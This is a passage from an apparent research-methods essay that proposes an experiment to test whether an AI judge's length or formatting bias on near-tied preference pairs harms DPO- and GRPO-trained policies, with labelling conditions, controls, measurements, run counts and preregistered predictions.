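Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared keeping near-ties, removing them and marking them as ties in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst made a clear pair, and the two closest in score made a near-tie. Adding near-ties to ordinary DPO lowered the quality of both translations and summaries and kept the policy closer to its starting model. Marking those pairs as ties avoided the loss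 in quality.

In this experiment, the near-tie labels came from the same metric that later graded the translations, so they were correct by the experiment's own standard and still did harm. This is a reason to expect some harm from near-ties even without bias. However, adding the near-ties also doubled the translation data, so the two policies differed in the amount of training data as well as in their labels.

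RLTHF, by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, partly tests the effect of better labels on hard pairs by adding human labels to GPT-4o's. On dialogue data, the policy's win rate was 58.1% when humans labelled suspected errors and 52.5% when they labelled the same number of random pairs. However, only the targeted version then relabelled the whole dataset, and suspected errors are not the same as near-ties.

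Three other studies come close, but none tests a judge's ordinary bias on near-tied pairs alone. Cho, Kim and Kim flipped labels based on answer length, but across all pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* kept the chosen answers the same and varied how much worse the rejected ones were, which changed results by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. That supports scepticism about the harm, although the study didn't vary the labels. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that labels alone can shift a model's preferences even when the answers don't differ meaningfully in quality, but they had deliberately given their judge an unusual preference to pass on.

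### Finding near-ties without the judge

In the experiment proposed here, every policy starts from the same model and trains on the same prompts and answers. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 answer pairs are near-ties. The other 16,000 are clear pairs, and their trusted labels are the same for every policy. These clear pairs should include long and formatted answers at the usual rate, among both winners and losers. If they included none, as in *From Lists to Emojis*, the experiment would exaggerate the harm.

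The judge under test cannot choose the near-ties, because its bias distorts its estimate of the gap in quality between two answers. One alternative is a panel of experts who check the facts and may vote for a tie. Some suitable data already exist in MultiPref, a dataset with several human votes on each pair of answers. Cho, Ahn and Yun counted 1,274 pairs in it that most annotators called ties, 4,774 on which annotators diverged and 4,413 on which they were unanimous. The diverging pairs are less useful, because people with strong and opposite tastes can also disagree.

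A split vote is also weaker evidence of a tie than it looks. Suppose six experts vote independently, and each must pick a winner.

| Chance that one expert prefers answer A | Quality gap on the Bradley–Terry scale | Chance of a 3–3 split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 31% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 28% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 8% |

A 3–3 split rules out most pairs with a large gap, but it hardly distinguishes an exact tie from a small real difference.

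Built pairs solve that problem. A writer or a model produces two versions of an answer with the same facts, making one longer, more formatted or more confident, and experts confirm that neither is better. Both versions should be rewrites, as in the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues made. Built pairs are less natural than the answers a policy produces, so the experiment needs both built and natural pairs. It also needs some built pairs with a small known fault, such as one missing detail.

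### Six ways to label the same pairs

The six policies differ only in how the 4,000 near-ties enter training. The first is trained on the judge's labels, and the second on the same judge's labels after a correction for its measured preference for length or formatting. The third is trained on expert labels, and the fourth on labels chosen by coin flip. The fifth is trained on the pairs marked as ties, and the sixth is trained without them.

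The experts who label the pairs should not be the people who selected them. If a pair qualified because six people split evenly, their votes favor neither answer, so a new panel has to decide.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Judge and random | the effect of bias beyond that of noise |
| Judge and removed | the net value of training on the judge's labels |
| Judge and expert | the gain from better labelling |
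| Judge and debiased | the gain from correcting the judge |
| Random and removed | the effect of noise |
| Marked as ties and removed | whether a tied pair is useful when its label is correct |

The comparison between the judge's labels and random labels is the most important. On exact ties, both sets of labels give every pair a winner and neither contains any information about quality, so they differ only in whether the winners share a feature. On pairs with a small real gap, the judge's labels may also be more accurate than random ones, which could hide some of the harm from bias. The experiment therefore needs to train separate policies on the two kinds of pair, or at least repeat this comparison with exact ties only.

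Exact ties don't work for the comparison with experts, because neither answer is better. They also don't work for comparing the debiased and random sets, because a perfectly debiased judge would label exact ties at random, and the two sets would differ only by chance. Both comparisons therefore use the pairs with a small known fault.

Removing the near-ties removes the judge's bias on them, but it also shortens training by a fifth unless the researchers repeat the clear pairs or add new ones, so they should try both a shorter run and one with extra clear pairs. Balanced labels on ties also limit how much the policy changes. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that when each answer is equally likely to be labelled the winner, the ideal DPO policy keeps the starting odds between them. A policy trained on the judge's labels can therefore differ from one trained without the near-ties because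 it has gained a bias, lost the restraint of balanced labels, or seen more data. The random labels help to separate these causes.

Before training, the researchers should check how well style alone predicts each set of labels. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a simple measure. If answers have a feature independently of each other, a classifier that sees only that feature can identify the winner with accuracy

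accuracy = ½ + ½ × |share of winners with the feature − share of losers with it|

If 80% of winners and 30% of losers use markdown, the accuracy is 75%. In pairs built so that exactly one answer has the feature, the accuracy is the share of labels on the more popular side, which is 50% for a fair coin, 62% for a mildly biased judge and 100% for a threshold judge. The check has to cover each subject separately, because a judge that prefers markdown in mathematics and prose in stories could score 50% overall, yet the policy could learn both habits.

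Curci and colleagues also show why this check matters. They paired answers from a larger and a smaller model and always labelled the larger model's answer as better, which made each model's style a clue to the label. A small OLMo policy trained on such data scored 0.1 points lower than before on four tests, averaged over several pairs of models. When trained on answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge, the policy gained 4.8 points. Both the answers and the way they were labelled differed between the two datasets, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of either, but it suggests that a consistent clue to the label can cancel the benefit of better answers.

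### A control with clear pairs

If the judge's labels and random labels produce similar policies, near-ties may be harmless, or the training may have been too short or too weak for any labels to matter. To tell these apart, the researchers choose 4,000 clear pairs, replace their labels with random ones and train another policy. This changes about 2,000 labels, as randomizing the near-tie labels does.

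The clear pairs given random labels should match the near-ties in length difference and in how far apart the model represents the two answers, since both affect the size of an update. If random labels on clear pairs make the policy noticeably worse while changing the near-tie labels makes no difference, the sceptic has good evidence. If neither change matters, the experiment has not tested the claim.

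### Outcomes that can reveal harm

A win rate alone can hide the harm. Suppose the judge-trained policy adds a factual error on 10% of prompts and wins only 20% of those comparisons, but wins 53.3% of the rest because its layout is clearer. Its overall win rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 53.3% = 50%. This can happen even when unbiased evaluators judge both the errors and the layout correctly. If they miss the errors, as Hosking's raters often did when an answer sounded assertive, the win rate hides even more of the harm.

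The experiment therefore needs four kinds of measurement:

- **Length at equal quality.** Experts write a checklist of what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and the researchers compare the lengths of answers that satisfy the same items. A longer answer that covers more of the list does not count as drift.
- **Confidence against accuracy.** The policy answers factual questions in its own words and states how likely it is to be right. The researchers compare those probabilities with checked answers.
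- **Factual errors.** Experts look up the claims in ordinary long answers, without knowing which policy wrote them.
- **Preference.** Evaluators compare the policies' answers, and the researchers correct the result for length.

Each candidate evaluator, human or AI, should first judge the constructed ties for every bias under study. In Soumik's test, GPT-4o was nearly neutral on length but slightly favored markdown.

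The questions should require free-form answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which a multiple-choice test missed serious damage. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward, with four runs at each of three penalty strengths.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
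| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | no clear change | no clear change |

Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning itself. The researchers attribute the damage to the length penalty discouraging hedging. They chose the penalty's size instead of estimating it from the reward model's bias, so a milder correction might not cause the same damage.

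Debiasing the labels for length could make the trained policy's answers shorter, which would look like success, while also making the policy overconfident. The researchers should take all four measurements from answers that the trained policies write, and should also test for sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out a shift from one bias to another.

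### What to vary

One setting would not settle a question that may depend on the setting. A reasonable starting point is DPO with hard labels, 20% near-ties, a bias of 0.5 and β = 0.1. From there, the researchers change one thing at a time:

| | Starting point | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of near-ties | 20% | 5%, 50% |
| Strength of bias | 0.5 | 0.2, 2 |
| KL penalty β | 0.1 | 0.05, 0.4 |
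| Training method | DPO, hard labels | reward model with soft labels, then GRPO; reward model with hard labels, then GRPO |

Researchers can't adjust a real judge's bias at will, but they can imitate it on exact ties by labelling the longer answer as the winner 55%, 62% or 88% of the time. The experiment still needs labels from a real judge, because a real judge may behave more like a threshold and may favour several features at once. Each soft label should be the judge's reported probability, even when the judge is overconfident.

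The two reward-model versions use the same reinforcement learning, so a difference between them comes from the labels. The experiment should test both versions with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A bias and a weak KL penalty may multiply each other's effects, so at least one extra run should combine the strongest bias with the weakest penalty.

Near-ties are harder to control when a judge scores the policy's answers during GRPO, because the answers do not exist until training begins. The researchers would need a trusted score for every answer, such as one from the experts' checklists. Whenever all the answers in a group earned the same trusted score, one policy would receive the judge's rewards, another random rewards and a third equal rewards, which cause no update. The policies would gradually produce different answers, so this version could show the total effect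 of the judge's rewards on near-ties but not the effect of labels on a fixed set of answers.

### How many comparisons and training runs?

By the formula in the section on parity, an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 52% instead of 50% requires 1.96 / 0.02² = 4,900 independent comparisons. Other measurements need different sample sizes for the same chance of detection.

| Goal | Number needed |
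|---|---|
| Detect 52% against 50%, comparing two policies directly | 4,900 comparisons |
| Detect a 2-point difference, comparing each policy with a baseline | 9,800 comparisons per policy |
| Show that two equal policies are within 2 points of an even split | about 6,600 comparisons |
| Detect a rise in answers with factual errors from 12% to 15% | about 2,000 checked answers per policy |

The direct comparison is cheaper than using a baseline, and showing equality takes more data than detecting a difference.

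These numbers allow for chance in the choice of prompts but not for chance in training, which may be the larger problem. Cho, Ahn and Yun trained ordinary DPO three times with different random seeds. Its win rates against a fixed DPO policy had standard deviations of 2.7 points on one set of prompts and 3.1 on another. If that is typical, the number of training runs needed for each set of labels is roughly

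runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 2² ≈ 35

Three runs estimate the spread between runs only roughly. Giving each pair of policies the same random seed and order of examples could also reduce the number of runs needed. Still, testing one judge-trained policy against one randomly labelled policy would provide little evidence about a 2-point effect, even with 4,900 comparisons.

The design above has nine settings. Training on the judge's labels and on random labels in each setting produces 18 policies, and the other four sets of labels and the clear-pair control bring the total to 23. At 35 training runs per policy, that is 805 runs, plus the extra runs on GRPO's division and on the combined settings. This is realistic for models with one or two billion parameters. A few runs with a larger model could then test whether the biggest effects persist.

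### Predictions to write down before training

The researchers also have to decide in advance how large a difference would be meaningful. Reasonable thresholds would be 2 points of win rate, a 10% change in length at equal quality, and 3 points in either the share of answers with factual errors or the gap between confidence and accuracy. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but if they were chosen after seeing the results, either side could pick ones that supported its view.

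| Verdict | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Minor | The judge's labels and random labels give results within every limit, including at a 50% share of near-ties, and removing the pairs does not help. Random labels on clear pairs do clear damage. |
| Harmful | The judge's labels lead to more factual errors, worse confidence or a lower win rate than random labels do, by more than the limit. The damage grows with the share of near-ties and the strength of the bias, under most training methods. |
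| Depends on the method | The damage exceeds a limit with hard labels or standard GRPO but stays within every limit with soft labels or without the division. |

A result is "within every limit" if its whole 95% margin of error is within each limit. If the margin crosses a limit, the result is undecided and more runs are needed.

The sceptic should expect the result in the first row, and damage that grew steadily with the number of near-ties would be strong evidence against that view. The opposing side should expect that growth, since its main argument is that bias adds up. If a bias of 2 on half the dataset left all four measurements unchanged, that would be strong evidence against the opposing side. The mathematics of training weight suggests the result in the third row, provided that the judge is not overconfident about exact ties.

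Some results would fit none of the rows. If the judge's labels and random labels did equal harm compared with removing the pairs, noise would be the problem, and correcting the judge's bias would not help. If expert labels did much better than both, the main harm would come from the information the judge missed. If a policy's answers grew 30% longer without more errors or worse confidence, the researchers should report that drift separately from any loss of quality.
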